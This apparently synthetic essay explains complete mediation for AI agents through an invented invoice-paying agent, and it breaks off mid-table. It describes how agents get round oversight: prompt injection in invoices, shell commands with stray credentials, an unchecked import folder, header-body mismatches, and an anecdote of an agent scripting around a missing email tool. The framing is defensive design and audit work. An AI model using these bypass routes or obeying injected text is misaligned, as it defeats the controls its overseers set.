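# Complete mediation in AI agent systems: how to define, check and limit the claim

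## What complete mediation means and what an AI agent is made of

Complete mediation is a principle of computer security that requires a system to check that every access to a protected resource is authorized before the access takes effect. The resource may be a file, a database or a bank account, and the access may be sought by a person or a program. The mediator is the component that receives each proposed access, decides whether to allow it, and enforces the decision. The principle dates from the 1970s, when many people had begun to share one large computer. It has become relevant again with AI agents, in which a language model proposes actions and ordinary software carries them out on someone's behalf.

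### The principle

The standard statement of complete mediation comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), in which Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. It reads, "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* traces the list to Multics, an early time-sharing system, from which Saltzer had drawn five principles in 1974. Saltzer and Schroeder pictured a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door, and most of their requirements follow from what the guard needs.

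Saltzer and Schroeder held that complete mediation implies a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request, because a list of permissions is useless if an impostor can use a name on it. The principle applies during start-up, crash recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation.

Saltzer and Schroeder also asked designers to be skeptical of reusing the result of an earlier check, and to update every remembered result when authority changes. Because checking takes time, designers will be tempted to check once and reuse the answer. But if an employee loses access to the payroll file at noon, a program that still relies on an answer from nine o'clock will let that employee in. It is harder to decide what to do when a file's owner withdraws permission while someone is using the file. Letting the person finish may expose sensitive data, but cutting the person off may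 badly disrupt legitimate work.

Saltzer and Kaashoek's textbook *Principles of Computer System Design* (2009) restates complete mediation as a check of authenticity, integrity and authorization on every requested action. That means the mediator should establish who sent the request, whether it arrived unaltered, and whether the sender is allowed what it requests.

Saltzer and Schroeder called preventing every unauthorized use a negative requirement. It is difficult to prove because it requires showing that the designers anticipated every possible threat. They offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

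### The reference monitor

Three years earlier, a panel working for the US Air Force had described a component that could do the checking. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972) explained in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that the danger was a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write programs. Locked rooms and guarded telephone lines don't stop such a user, so the defense has to be in whatever controls the running of programs.

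The panel's answer was the reference monitor. It validates each reference that a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of the references authorized for that user. One can draw the list as a matrix, with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and the permitted operations (read, write, execute) in the cells. Anderson attached three requirements to the mechanism:

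1. It must be tamper-proof. If an attacker can alter the monitor or its list, its approvals mean nothing.
2. It must always be invoked. If designers suspend it for some group of programs, those programs have become part of the security mechanism, and they in turn must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

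Complete mediation is the second requirement. The other two give someone outside the project a reason to believe it.

Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial system, the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware had a register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a reference monitor of a sort. But programs relied on the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended, so the monitor was not always invoked. Treating the supervisor itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. Several teams had also already broken into the system, which showed that it was not tamperproof.

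The concept also assumes that the system has positively identified its users, that the premises and communication lines are secure, and that the hardware works. For AI agents, the assumption about identification is the problematic one.

### Why an operating system suits the principle

On an ordinary computer, a program cannot operate the disk or the network card directly. It has to make a system call, which is a request from a known set, such as opening a file, starting a process or connecting to an address. The kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, then carries out the request or refuses it. Hardware enforces this. In the scheme that Saltzer and Schroeder described, a single bit in the processor marks whether privileged operations are available. A user program can switch that bit on only through an instruction that simultaneously hands control to the supervisor at a planned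 entry point, so the program cannot gain the privilege and keep running its own code. The entry points are therefore few and known, and a check can be placed at each one.

This still works when the program is an AI agent. Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, built a mediator for agents that write software. One test used a malicious tool called validate_patch, which performs its described function and then silently deletes a system file that holds group passwords. The deletion doesn't show in the agent's prompt, tool calls or tool outputs, and two defenses that examine only those failed to stop it. But deleting a file requires a system call, which AgentBouncer intercepted and blocked before the kernel acted on it. The agent then finished its legitimate task. Across 340 attacks of various kinds, the success rate fell from 99.41% for an unsupervised agent to 10.59% with AgentBouncer.

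To save time, AgentBouncer also stores its decisions for the rest of a run, and it can extend permission for one directory to everything inside it. Saltzer and Schroeder urged skepticism about this kind of shortcut.

An agent runtime can imitate the kernel's short list of entry points. The runtime in *Governed MCP* (2026), for example, offers agents 18 functions for reaching the system around them. Checking actions at the level of system calls has a weakness, because the calls carry little meaning. A call that sends encrypted bytes to a server looks much the same whether the bytes contain a search query or a transfer of €50,000. Joos and Pradel handle network requests with a separate proxy.

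### The parts of an agent

The example from here on is an invented company that uses an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment on the company's server with its own files and network settings.

The model takes in text and returns text. A provider runs the model, and the company calls it over the network. The model can return a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments, but it cannot open a file or send money itself.

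The harness is the program around the model. It builds the model's inputs, reads its outputs and runs its tool calls. Joos and Pradel describe a typical loop. The harness sends the model the record of the task so far, adds the model's reasoning and tool calls to that record, runs each call, adds the results, and repeats until the task is complete or the budget runs out.

The invoice agent's tools run in different places. Its file tool is a function inside the harness. Its shell tool runs any command the model writes, and a command can start other programs that make no tool calls. Payments go through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used protocol that lets agents discover and call tools on separate servers. The company has placed a gateway between the agent and the payments server to mediate that traffic. Web search is a provider-hosted tool, which runs on the model provider's servers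 during a model call, outside the company's systems.

Memory consists of notes that the harness saves at the end of one session and adds to the model's input in a later one, so a sentence saved in March can influence a payment in June.

The agent can also start a sub-agent, a second agent with its own model calls, and hand it part of the work. This makes it harder to meet the old requirement to identify the source of a request. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a chain in which a person delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to an executing agent, which invokes a tool. Tallam argues that existing authorization software typically keeps a record of only the most recent caller, and so loses the information needed to decide whether the person's authority extends that far down the chain.

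No single component in this arrangement controls every access point, as a kernel would. The company, the model provider and the payments firm each control some of them, so a claim of complete mediation for an agent has to name the access points it covers.

### One payment, from prompt to bank

Suppose a clerk wants to pay a printer, Harrow Print, for invoice 4471.

1. The clerk types the request. The harness joins it to the standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools and the notes from memory, and sends everything to the hosted model.
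2. The model returns a call to the file tool, naming the invoice. The harness reads the file and adds its text to the record: €1,840, with an account number.
3. The harness sends the longer record to the model, which returns a payment call with the payee, account, amount and invoice number.
4. The harness turns the call into an MCP message and sends it to the gateway.
5. The gateway compares the message with the company's policy, say a list of approved payees and a ceiling of €5,000, and records its decision. If the decision is to allow, it forwards the message to the payments service.
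6. The payments service applies its own rules and instructs the bank, which debits the company's account.
7. A confirmation returns through the gateway to the harness, which adds it to the record and later saves a note to memory.

Money moves only at step 6. Until then the payment is text, and either the gateway or the payments service can stop it.

The gateway receives the payment message but not the exchange with the model provider, the reading of the invoice, or anything the shell tool does. If the container held a credential for the payments service and its network settings allowed a direct connection, one shell command could make the payment without going through the gateway. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a mediator in a similar position, a proxy between the agent and an MCP tool server, and claims all three reference-monitor properties for it. Its claim of complete mediation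 depends on a deployment with no other path to the tools. *Kairos* (2026) makes the general point that a monitor at the layer that dispatches tool calls observes only the actions an agent declares.

### Checking, recording and judging

Checking means comparing a request with the requester's authority before acting on it. It is easily confused with recording what happened or judging whether the request was a good idea.

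Saltzer and Schroeder discussed recording as a possible substitute for prevention. They gave the example of a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get at the papers but will damage the cabinet, and the next legitimate user will notice. They thought the approach worked poorly in computers, where a clever attacker can repair the damage and erase the traces. Even a prompt and accurate record can come too late to prevent harm. Joos and Pradel also tested a defense against the validate_patch attack that watches events and kills the offending process. It correctly flagged the deletion, but only after the file was gone. Similarly, a log entry made just after the bank has paid the wrong account can't stop the payment, though it may help the company recover the money. Records can also serve as evidence to an outsider that the checking took place.

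Judging is harder to separate, because policies can include some of it. A payment of €1,840 to an approved payee passes the gateway's check even if the printer never delivered. The company can also require human approval, and a mediator can enforce that requirement. The monitor in *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorizing agents' actions, checks that an approval exists and then consumes it so that it cannot be reused. The design relies on the reviewer having judged correctly.

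Experiments can partly show how much a richer policy can handle. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, studied calls whose arguments come from trusted data but which the user never authorized. In the invoice example, the agent might pay a genuine supplier without the clerk asking it to. A mediator that checked only where the arguments came from let through all 50 such attacks. Their own mediator, which also compares arguments with a contract stating the user's intent, let through none. A check in the style of CaMeL, an earlier defense, also stopped all 50 but rejected 16 of 50 harmless tasks. The numbers are small, and the results depend on having the user's intent in a form that software can check. *Kairos* doubts that intent can be specified in advance, and concludes that a monitor limited to allowing or refusing must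 err towards either blocking legitimate work or letting attacks through. Tallam adds that a series of individually permitted steps can together amount to data theft.

A system can therefore have complete mediation and a bad policy. Complete mediation guarantees that a check precedes every access in scope, but whether the resulting decisions are good needs a separate argument.

### Why instructions in a prompt are not mediation

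The company might write its €5,000 payment ceiling into the agent's standing instructions. A good model will probably comply nearly always. But the instruction is only one of many pieces of text that shape the model's output, and the harness runs whatever tool call the model returns. No component compares the amount with the ceiling, so if the model returns a call for €50,000, the harness will run it.

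The instruction fails each of Anderson's requirements. It can be tampered with, because the invoice text enters the same input and a dishonest supplier can add a line saying that the limit has gone up. This is prompt injection, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) defines as input that alters a model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend. The security foundation OWASP again put it first in its August 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models. The instruction is also not always invoked, since a sub-agent may start with a different prompt and a script launched from the shell runs without checking any prompt. Finally, the instruction cannot be fully verified, because nobody can test a model's response to every possible input.

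OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* advises developers to have downstream systems authorize actions and validate every request against policy, rather than let the model decide what it may do. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* gives the same advice for the services behind a mobile app.

A language model can still be part of a mediator, as in Joos and Pradel's system, where one decides the difficult cases. It can do this because the system call waits for its decision, and a refused call fails with a permission error whatever the agent's own model does next. The decision may still be wrong, and it is hard to see how such a component could meet Anderson's demand for complete analysis. A prompt can reduce the number of bad requests that reach the gateway, but the gateway or the payments service behind it has to enforce the €5,000 ceiling.

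## How to state a claim of complete mediation

Once the gateway enforces the €5,000 ceiling, the company may want to tell its auditor that the agent's payments are completely mediated. The auditor can't test that statement as it stands. It doesn't identify the version of the system, the routes to the money that the company considered, or what the gateway can read when it decides. A testable claim has a blank for each of these:

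> Under assumptions A, in deployment D during period W, every crossing in set C passes through mediator M before it takes effect, and M can read fields V.

A crossing is a point where a request, data or an effect passes between the agent and something outside it. The set C contains the declared crossings, meaning those the claim applies to. For the invoice agent, a first attempt might read:

> In the production container, from 1 to 31 August 2026, every payment call passes through the MCP gateway before it takes effect. The gateway can read the payee, account, amount and invoice number. This holds if the gateway alone has a credential for the payments service and refuses requests whenever it fails.

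The deployment and period matter because a new tool, network rule or software version can open a route that nobody has checked.

A claim often depends on its assumptions more than a reader expects. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a monitor for tool calls whose policies are written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. It proves that any call the monitor allows satisfies the policy. This guarantees that the agent cannot cause a forbidden change only if the monitor's observations match the real environment and every consequential tool call passes through the monitor. The second condition is complete mediation, which the proof assumes, so someone still has to establish it for each deployment.

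*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) gives a fuller list of conditions for claiming that a monitor prevents violations. Every effect has to pass through an installed decision point. Decisions and effects have to happen in sequence, so that the monitor checks each request against what has happened so far. The monitor has to reject every forbidden step before it runs, and a rejection or a failure has to block the action. One call the developers forgot to route through the monitor can invalidate the argument.

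Someone should also be responsible for each assumption. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an agent attaches a machine-checkable proof to each tool call, and a program called the Airlock checks the proof before running the call. In the paper's payment example, the budget guarantee depends partly on the payment provider never charging more than the limit on each instruction. The Airlock can't enforce this, so either the provider has to support it or the parties have to accept the risk. Similarly, the invoice company could make its network team responsible for the container's routes and the payments firm responsible for rejecting unknown credentials.

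### Paths, declared crossings and actual checks

Let P be all the paths from the agent to the protected resources, C the declared crossings, and M* the crossings that the mediator actually checks. The claim in the template requires C to lie within M*, whereas complete mediation in Saltzer and Schroeder's unqualified sense requires all of P to lie within M*.

A claim can therefore fall short in two ways. Known gaps are crossings that the company listed but the mediator doesn't check, so they are in C but not in M*. Unlisted paths are in P but not in C. Suppose an investigation of the invoice agent found four paths to the company's money.

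| Path | In C? | In M*? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main agent's payment call, through the gateway | Yes | Yes | Covered |
| A sub-agent's payment call, which an old configuration file sends straight to the payments server | Yes | No | Known gap |
| A shell command using a payments credential that someone left in the container | No | No | Unlisted path |
| The file tool writing to a folder from which the payments service imports batches each night | No | No | Unlisted path |

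The known gap makes the claim false as written. The company can find the gap by sending a test request through each crossing in C and checking for the gateway's decision. It can then reroute the sub-agent's calls, or remove them from C and publish them as a residual, a path, field or channel that the claim explicitly excludes.

Unlisted paths are harder to find. Even exhaustive testing of the crossings in C would not reveal the overnight folder. To find it, someone has to start from the payments service and check what it accepts and from whom. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's problem of proving a negative requirement.

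An unlisted path can also make the checks on listed paths unreliable. Suppose the company adds a monthly budget of €20,000, and the gateway's ledger shows €17,000 spent. A shell command then pays €2,500 without going through the gateway. When the agent requests €1,840 for Harrow Print, the gateway calculates a total of €18,840 and allows the payment, but the true total is €21,340. The gateway checked the request before it took effect and applied the right rule, but its ledger was missing the €2,500 payment.

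Ciliberto and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action outside the Airlock makes the world unsafe and the record doesn't change, the record no longer describes the world. If the record changes to show the breach, either the model of what could happen during the call omitted the breach, or the model included it and the call could not have passed the check. Enlarging the model to cover everything an unconfined agent might do can therefore leave a system that is safe but refuses every request.

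### When two requests look the same

The fields V limit what a mediator can enforce. Let v(x) be everything the mediator can use in deciding request x: the fields it can read, its record of earlier events, its policy and its clock. Its decision is a function d of that view. Suppose the policy permits x and forbids y, but v(x) = v(y). Then d(v(x)) = d(v(y)), so the mediator must either allow both requests, which breaks the policy on y, or refuse both, which breaks it on x. No mediator with that view can enforce the policy, whatever rules it uses.

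He and Yu (2026) prove in *When AI Agents Commit* that a gate can't use coin tosses to separate a valid request from an invalid one when everything else it receives is identical. If the gate has any chance of allowing the valid request, some sequence of tosses leads it to do so, and the same sequence leads it to allow the invalid one. A gate that never allows an invalid request must therefore refuse both.

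On Monday, an invoice agent runs `sh reconcile.sh`, which starts a script that compares invoices with the bank statement. By Tuesday, the script has an extra line that sends the supplier list to an outside server. A mediator that reads only the text of shell commands receives the same text on both days, so it cannot allow Monday's run and refuse Tuesday's.

The company can refuse all scripts, accept the risk, or give the mediator more information. Adding a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, would distinguish Monday's script from Tuesday's. But a script can load a second file or download instructions, so two runs with the same hash can still do different things. A record of earlier events would help if the file tool had written the extra line, because the mediator could have recorded the write, but not if another script had made the change unobserved. *Kairos* states such limits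 explicitly. It treats temporary files inside the agent's environment as part of the agent and doesn't mediate them, and its guarantees cover only the sequence of events that the monitor observes.

Another option is to check the script's actions as they happen, as Joos and Pradel do. Tuesday's script could then finish its comparison even if AgentBouncer blocked the transfer. *Tether* (2026) traces system calls, infers from them what a command is doing, and applies policies that take earlier actions into account. On two benchmarks for coding agents, it caught every violation and raised false alarms on 2.3% to 5.0% of the harmless runs. Those figures cover only runs whose actions Tether can model, and any claim based on them should include that restriction.

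Moving the mediator to a lower level can also lose information, however. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) places its monitor where the agent invokes tools. Its policies can refer to which model call produced a message and which approvals preceded an action, which a bare system call doesn't record. But the events available to these policies are tool calls and messages, not system calls. A claim therefore has to give V for the mediator that the company uses.

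Designers sometimes deliberately limit what a monitor can see. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), one monitor can withdraw a fixed set of tools whenever the agent reads untrusted input, and its decision cannot depend on the input's contents. A malicious invoice therefore can't influence the decision, but the agent loses the same tools after reading an honest one.

### Which policies a monitor can enforce

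Even a mediator that could read everything could enforce only some kinds of policy. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) summarizes Schneider's result from 2000 that execution monitors enforce only safety properties. An execution monitor watches a program's steps and stops it before a step that would break the policy. A safety property is a rule whose violation happens at a definite point, so a finite record of the run is enough to prove the violation.

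"Never pay more than €5,000 at once" is a safety property, because a single payment of €6,000 violates it. "The company eventually pays every approved invoice" is not a safety property, because the company might still pay an overdue invoice later, so no finite record proves a violation. *VIGIL* (2026) restates Schneider's limit as safety properties that a security automaton can recognize by observing the execution. The word "observing" connects this limit with the previous one, because a violation must happen at a definite point and the monitor must be able to recognize it there.

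A gateway that can only allow or refuse requests can't enforce a rule such as "The company pays every approved invoice within 30 days". The rule has a definite moment of violation, but the gateway can't cause a payment to happen. According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a safeguard can suppress only events that the system controls, and the system doesn't control the passing of a day. Ciliberto and colleagues address this by giving the Airlock a control step that it runs without the agent. They prove that, for a contract with a deadline, the Airlock will in time start either the agreed settlement or the termination procedure, such as a refund, but they don't prove that the agent finishes the work.

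Later researchers designed monitors that can do more than stop execution. The edit automata described in *What Can Be Enforced?* can suppress an action and reinsert it later, which lets them enforce a larger class of policies. A gateway that holds a payment until a manager approves it does something similar.

A practical mediator also has to keep working after it refuses a request. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* notes that a monitor that counts a blocked attempt as a permanent violation may refuse every later request, even harmless ones. The paper instead proposes a gate that checks whether the current request is permissible given what has actually happened. Clearing the monitor's memory after each refusal would be a mistake, because that memory may contain an approval or the withdrawal of one.

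### Snapshot and live state

The value of a field listed in V may be out of date. *Cognitive Admission Control* (He and Yu, 2026) distinguishes the snapshot that a controller can read from the live state of the system it is about to change. Many live states are compatible with the same snapshot, and the controller cannot tell which is real. By the identical-view argument, a decision is therefore safe only if it is right for every live state that the snapshot allows.

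Suppose the gateway must not overdraw the company's account, and its last reading showed a balance of €2,500. If the company knows that at most €500 can have left the account since then, the balance is at least €2,000 and the gateway can allow the €1,840 payment. If €900 could have left, the balance may be only €1,600, and the gateway has to refuse or take a new reading. The limit on what can change between readings is an assumption, so A should include it. Ciliberto and colleagues take the same precaution in their proofs, which have to cover every state compatible with what the agent can read and every change that could occur over a stated number of control steps before the call runs.

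He and Yu tested the distinction on 13 simulated scenarios in which an agent switches a database to a standby copy, with 30 variations of each. A controller that checked whether the proposal was authorized and met fixed constraints made the switch in all 390 trials and caused harm in 180. Their own controller, which also required evidence about the standby and rechecked conditions just before acting, completed 120 switches and caused no harm. A simpler controller that reread the live conditions also completed 120, but caused harm in the 30 trials where supposedly separate approvals shared one faulty source.

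He and Yu built the scenarios around their controller's mechanisms, so the counts illustrate the logic and don't estimate failure rates in practice. Rechecking also doesn't cover changes to the system that happen after the controller forwards a request and before the request takes effect.

### No other way to act, or coverage with residuals

Ciliberto and colleagues hold that mediation is complete only if the agent "has no other way to act." They define the agent as every process that runs for it: the model, the code that drives the model, and any process that those start. The reconciliation script is therefore part of the agent under this definition.

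The requirement is stated as an assumption of isolation. The agent may act on the system only through the requests that the Airlock runs. Nothing else it does, through files, network connections, shared memory or any other channel, may change the world, the contract's records or a tool that is already running. Each tool receives only the input that the Airlock fixed at the start of the call, and nothing the agent computes during the call may affect its course.

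Isolation gives engineers a proof that covers every agent. Under isolation, anything that can happen during a tool call while the agent is running can also happen without the agent. Engineers can therefore study the tool and its outside services once, without the agent, and their conclusions still hold if the company changes models or if a malicious invoice redirects the current one.

Ciliberto and colleagues call isolation sufficient but not necessary. An agent may keep direct access to a service if nothing it could do with that access would break the guarantee. Permission to read a public list of exchange rates would probably qualify, if the list is all the agent can reach that way.

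Their usual way to achieve isolation is a sandbox with no network route except, where the contract allows it, one to the model provider. That exception is a problem for the invoice agent because the provider also runs the web search tool, so a model call can send a query to the outside world without going through the company's gateway. On the strict view, this gives the agent another way to act, and the company would have to turn search off or show that nothing sent through it could do harm.

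*Metis* (Yu, 2026) describes a software agent runtime of the same name, which sends built-in tools, plugins and MCP tools through one registry and one permission gate. Yu doesn't claim process isolation for it. Yu observes that an agent may be able to produce the same effect through a file tool, a shell command, a plugin, an alias or an MCP service, and that these routes may meet different checks. A report on a gate should therefore name the routes the gate mediates. Yu calls the resulting claim "architectural coverage with explicit residuals."

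The remaining gaps are specific enough for a reader to act on. Metis assumes that each tool correctly declares the permissions it needs, and Yu doesn't claim that tools have no hidden side effects. If a user selects the mode that bypasses permission prompts, some hard checks remain, but the call proceeds if the optional classifier fails. A companion program that controls the mouse and keyboard keeps its record of the frontmost application for 250 milliseconds by default, so the target can change between the check and the click.

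Yu tested the permission gate with one authorized and one unauthorized action on each of five routes, and the gate decided all ten cases correctly. Yu checked only the decisions and did not run the actions. The results support the claim that the gate's decisions are consistent across these five routes, but they can't show that no other routes exist.

Ciliberto and colleagues shrink P until it fits inside M*, while Yu accepts that part of P lies outside and publishes what is known of that part. The strict standard gives the stronger guarantee, but its proof rests on assumptions about the sandbox, the tools and outside services, and those assumptions can fail. Yu's approach suits systems that nobody can fully isolate, but a list of residuals contains only what its author noticed. The invoice company can apply the strict standard to its money, by keeping the payments credential in the gateway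 and closing the other routes, and Yu's approach to its confidential data, by declaring web search as a residual.

### Can a narrow list make any claim true?

A skeptic could object that the template is too easy to satisfy. If C is empty, the claim is true of any system. If the company fills C from the gateway's own log, the claim is circular, because C then contains only crossings the gateway checks. A vendor could claim "complete mediation of all declared crossings" for a product that misses most of what an agent does.

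The same trick works with the conditions that a mediator evaluates. He and Yu make this point in *When AI Agents Commit* about gates whose guarantees cover only a list of constraints. Suppose two cases agree on every listed constraint and differ only in something the list omits, such as whether a supplier's certificate is still valid. The gate can admit both without breaking its guarantee, even though one of the actions is unjustified.

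The company must derive C, the set of paths its claim covers, from the protected resources rather than choose it freely. It should describe each resource as the people who would bear the loss would describe it, so "the company's money" rather than "the payments interface." It then works backwards from the resource to find who holds credentials for it, what the service accepts as an instruction, and which files or settings change the service's behavior. Every path it finds goes either into C or onto a published list of residuals, with a reason for leaving it out of C. A good test is whether someone who had never seen the mediator could have drawn up the same list of paths.

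Suppose the company corrects the sub-agent's configuration and removes the stray credential, but its accountants still need the overnight folder. Its revised claim could read:

> The protected resource is the company's money. In the production container, from 1 to 30 September 2026, every payment call by the agent or a sub-agent passes through the MCP gateway before it takes effect. The gateway can read the payee, account, amount, invoice number and its own ledger. This holds if only the gateway has a payments credential, and if it refuses requests whenever it fails. The claim excludes payments that the payments service makes from files in the overnight folder, which the agent can write to and the gateway does not check. The gateway's ledger omits those payments.

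An auditor would notice at once that the agent can avoid the €5,000 ceiling by using the folder, and that the monthly total may be wrong. The claim is narrow and reveals weaknesses in the system, but it gives the auditor enough detail to ask the company to make the folder read-only for the agent.

The objection is still partly valid, because nobody can prove that the inventory of paths is complete, and a company can still describe its resources too narrowly. But an outsider can challenge a stated resource or test a stated crossing, which isn't possible when the claim is only that "all agent actions are mediated".

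### What the claim covers about the model's inputs

The company may also want to claim that a mediator handles everything the model reads. *When AI Agents Commit* needs such a claim because an agent may reason for several seconds while the data, policies and approvals behind its proposal change. Before the gate commits the action, it must be able to identify which inputs to check again.

Their definition of "closed-input mediated capture" requires every operational input to reach the model through a trusted, mediated channel. These inputs include database results, files, tool results, stored memory, human approvals, policies and credentials. The mediator records a token for each value it exposes, and a summary must reference its sources. A note that the invoice agent saved in March would therefore need a link to the document it came from.

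Under the definition, such a record covers everything the mediator made available to the model. He and Yu call this a conservative superset and don't claim to identify the facts that influenced the output. The contract excludes knowledge the model acquired in training unless it comes back in through a mediated channel. For invoice 4471, the record could show that the invoice and a memory note were in the model's input before it proposed the payment, but not that the model took the account number from the invoice rather than from its training. The gateway still has to compare the account with the approved list.

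He and Yu also separate two facts about a document that are easy to confuse. One token records that its contents haven't changed, and another records why it counted as the current version. If Harrow Print changes banks, last year's letter with its old account details is still unaltered, but a payment based on that letter goes to the wrong account.

Mediation is not complete if any channel bypasses the mediator, as provider-hosted web search does for the invoice company. The search results enter the model's input on the provider's servers, where the company's mediator can't capture them first. If the company turned search off and recorded everything the harness sends, it could claim that it captured every operational input to the model, but not that the model relied on those inputs alone.

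## Listing the crossings and what can be seen at each

The invoice company found its overnight folder by starting from the payments service and checking what it accepts. That method alone would have missed web search, because someone tracing payment instructions has no reason to look at the model provider. A usable inventory comes from three searches: back from each protected resource, forward from each credential and capability, and through every method of the protocols the agent uses. Different people can do these searches separately and then compare their lists.

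### Back from each resource

*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) starts with lasting effects, such as a deleted document or a new ledger entry, before considering buttons and tools. For each effect, an engineer identifies the component that finally makes the change, called the durable sink, and then traces back to every entry point through which someone could request that change.

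In *Your Agent Has a Side Door*, Ben Greenberg retells a story from Accenture's Michael Forrester about an employee who wanted an agent to send email. The company hadn't given the agent an email tool, so the agent wrote a PowerShell script and sent the message through Outlook with the employee's access. Greenberg therefore starts from the action of sending email and lists the routes to it: the MCP tool, the shell, a browser already signed in to webmail, and any API token that permits mail. For each route, he records which identity the mail service receives, because the service uses that identity to decide what to permit.

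The same note helps with the overnight folder. A payment call through the gateway reaches the payments service under the gateway's credential, and the service can attach limits to that credential. A file that the agent writes to the folder arrives through the accountants' import job instead, so the service applies the accountants' limits and cannot detect that the agent wrote it.

The company also has to protect its supplier data and the gateway itself. For the data, it searches back from every place outside the company that could receive a copy. For the gateway, it starts from the policy file and the ledger, because an agent that can edit the list of approved payees can pay anyone without breaking a rule.

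### Forward from each credential and capability

This search starts in the container. An engineer lists what the agent's processes hold and what they can do, and asks what each item could change or reveal:

- The model provider's key lets the harness send text to the provider and use any hosted tool that the account allows. This is how web search gets onto the list.
- Through the mounted folders, the file tool and the shell can read invoices and write to the overnight folder.
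- The shell can run every program in the container's image. A command can also leave a process or a scheduled job behind after it returns.
- The network settings permit connections to certain addresses, and perhaps name lookups, which can carry data to an outside server even when ordinary connections fail.
- The harness can start a sub-agent, which may inherit everything above.

A tool's credentials are easy to overlook. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) advises MCP programs that communicate over a local process's standard input and output to take credentials from the environment, the settings that the operating system passes to a program. If the shell runs with the same settings, any command run in it can read the credentials.

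### Through every protocol method

A gateway rule for `tools/call`, the method that runs a tool, covers one MCP method among many. The project that maintains MCP names each version by its date. The main methods and messages in the 2026-07-28 version, the latest release as of October 2026, are these:

| MCP method or message | What it carries |
|---|---|
| `server/discover` | The server's supported versions, capabilities and stated identity |
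| `tools/list`, `prompts/list`, `resources/list`, `resources/templates/list` | Names, descriptions and formats, many of which the harness copies into the model's input |
| `tools/call` | A tool's name and arguments, and its result |
| `resources/read`, `prompts/get` | Documents, data and ready-made prompts |
| `completion/complete` | A partly typed argument, and the server's suggestions for finishing it |
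| `subscriptions/listen` | A long-lived stream of notices that tools, prompts or resources have changed |
| `notifications/progress`, `notifications/message` | Progress reports and log text for a request still running |
| `tasks/get`, `tasks/update` (an extension) | The state of long-running work, and new input to it |
| `elicitation/create`, `sampling/createMessage`, `roots/list` | A server's request for information from the user, text from the client's model, or a list of directories |

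The requests in the last row used to travel from server to client as separate messages. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, a server now puts them in its reply to the original call and marks that reply `input_required`. The client then repeats the call with the answers attached. A gateway that inspects calls but not replies would miss the payments server's questions to the clerk. The gateway also has to recognize the repeated call, because one question about a €1,840 payment produces two payment calls, and a ledger that counted both would show €3,680.

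Long-running work creates a similar gap. A server may answer a tool call with a task handle, an identifier for work still in progress, even if the client didn't ask for one. If the payments server then accepts a corrected account number through `tasks/update`, a gateway that checks only `tools/call` would not compare the new account with the approved list.

Handles can also hide the content of an ordinary tool call. The current version has no protocol-level sessions, so a server that keeps state between calls issues a handle, which the client passes back as an argument. A call to submit `batch_17` doesn't include the payees or amounts in the batch, so the gateway must record them when the agent creates it.

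A gateway can't group requests by connection either. The *Overview* allows clients to mix unrelated requests on one connection and forbids servers from inferring state from earlier requests. Each request must carry the protocol version and the client's capabilities. The client's name and version are optional, and the protocol doesn't verify them, so the *Overview* advises against using them for security decisions.

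Some gateways may read only the headers, the short labels that precede the body of a web message. Model Context Protocol (2026) presents this as an advantage in its release announcement, because a gateway can authorize requests without parsing the body. The required headers give the method and, for some methods, the name of the tool, prompt or resource, but not the amount of a payment. The Agentic AI Foundation describes an option that helps, in which a server can mark simple arguments that conforming clients must then copy into headers too.

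The headers are reliable only if something compares them with the body they are copied from. The Model Context Protocol proposal for these headers requires servers that process the body to reject any mismatch. If the company's payments server failed to do so, an agent could send a request whose header names a harmless tool but whose body makes a payment. A gateway that reads only the headers would allow it, so the company should either have the gateway compare the two or list the server's check as an assumption.

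Finally, a message can cause a connection outside MCP. A tool's description may include an icon's web address, and a harness that displays icons will contact that address. Argument formats can also refer to definitions stored elsewhere on the network. The *Overview* forbids software from fetching these definitions automatically, except in an optional mode.

### Comparing the lists

A path that appears in only one search is worth checking again. The overnight folder should appear twice, among the inputs to the payments service and among the folders the agent can write to. Web search appears only in the search from the container, which may lead the company to notice that it never listed its supplier data as a resource. The server's questions to the clerk appear only in the search through MCP.

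Unmatched items are useful too. The company should probably remove any credential that nobody can connect to a task. If the payments service accepts standing orders and no listed tool creates them, it still has to find out who can submit one.

Zhu and Wang recommend collecting evidence from both ends of each path. Someone reading the source code can miss tools that a program registers while it runs, or routes that exist only in the network configuration. The sink's records show effects that arrived by an unexpected route, but they can't prove that a refused request had no other route to the sink.

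The comparison gives at least twelve kinds of crossing for the invoice agent. The table is based on an observer at the crossing that can read whole messages, but the company's actual gateway may be able to read less.

| Crossing | Observable inputs | Observable outputs | What the fields do not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model request | Standing instructions, conversation, tool descriptions, memory notes | The request as sent, with the model's name and settings | Text the provider adds; which parts will influence the answer |
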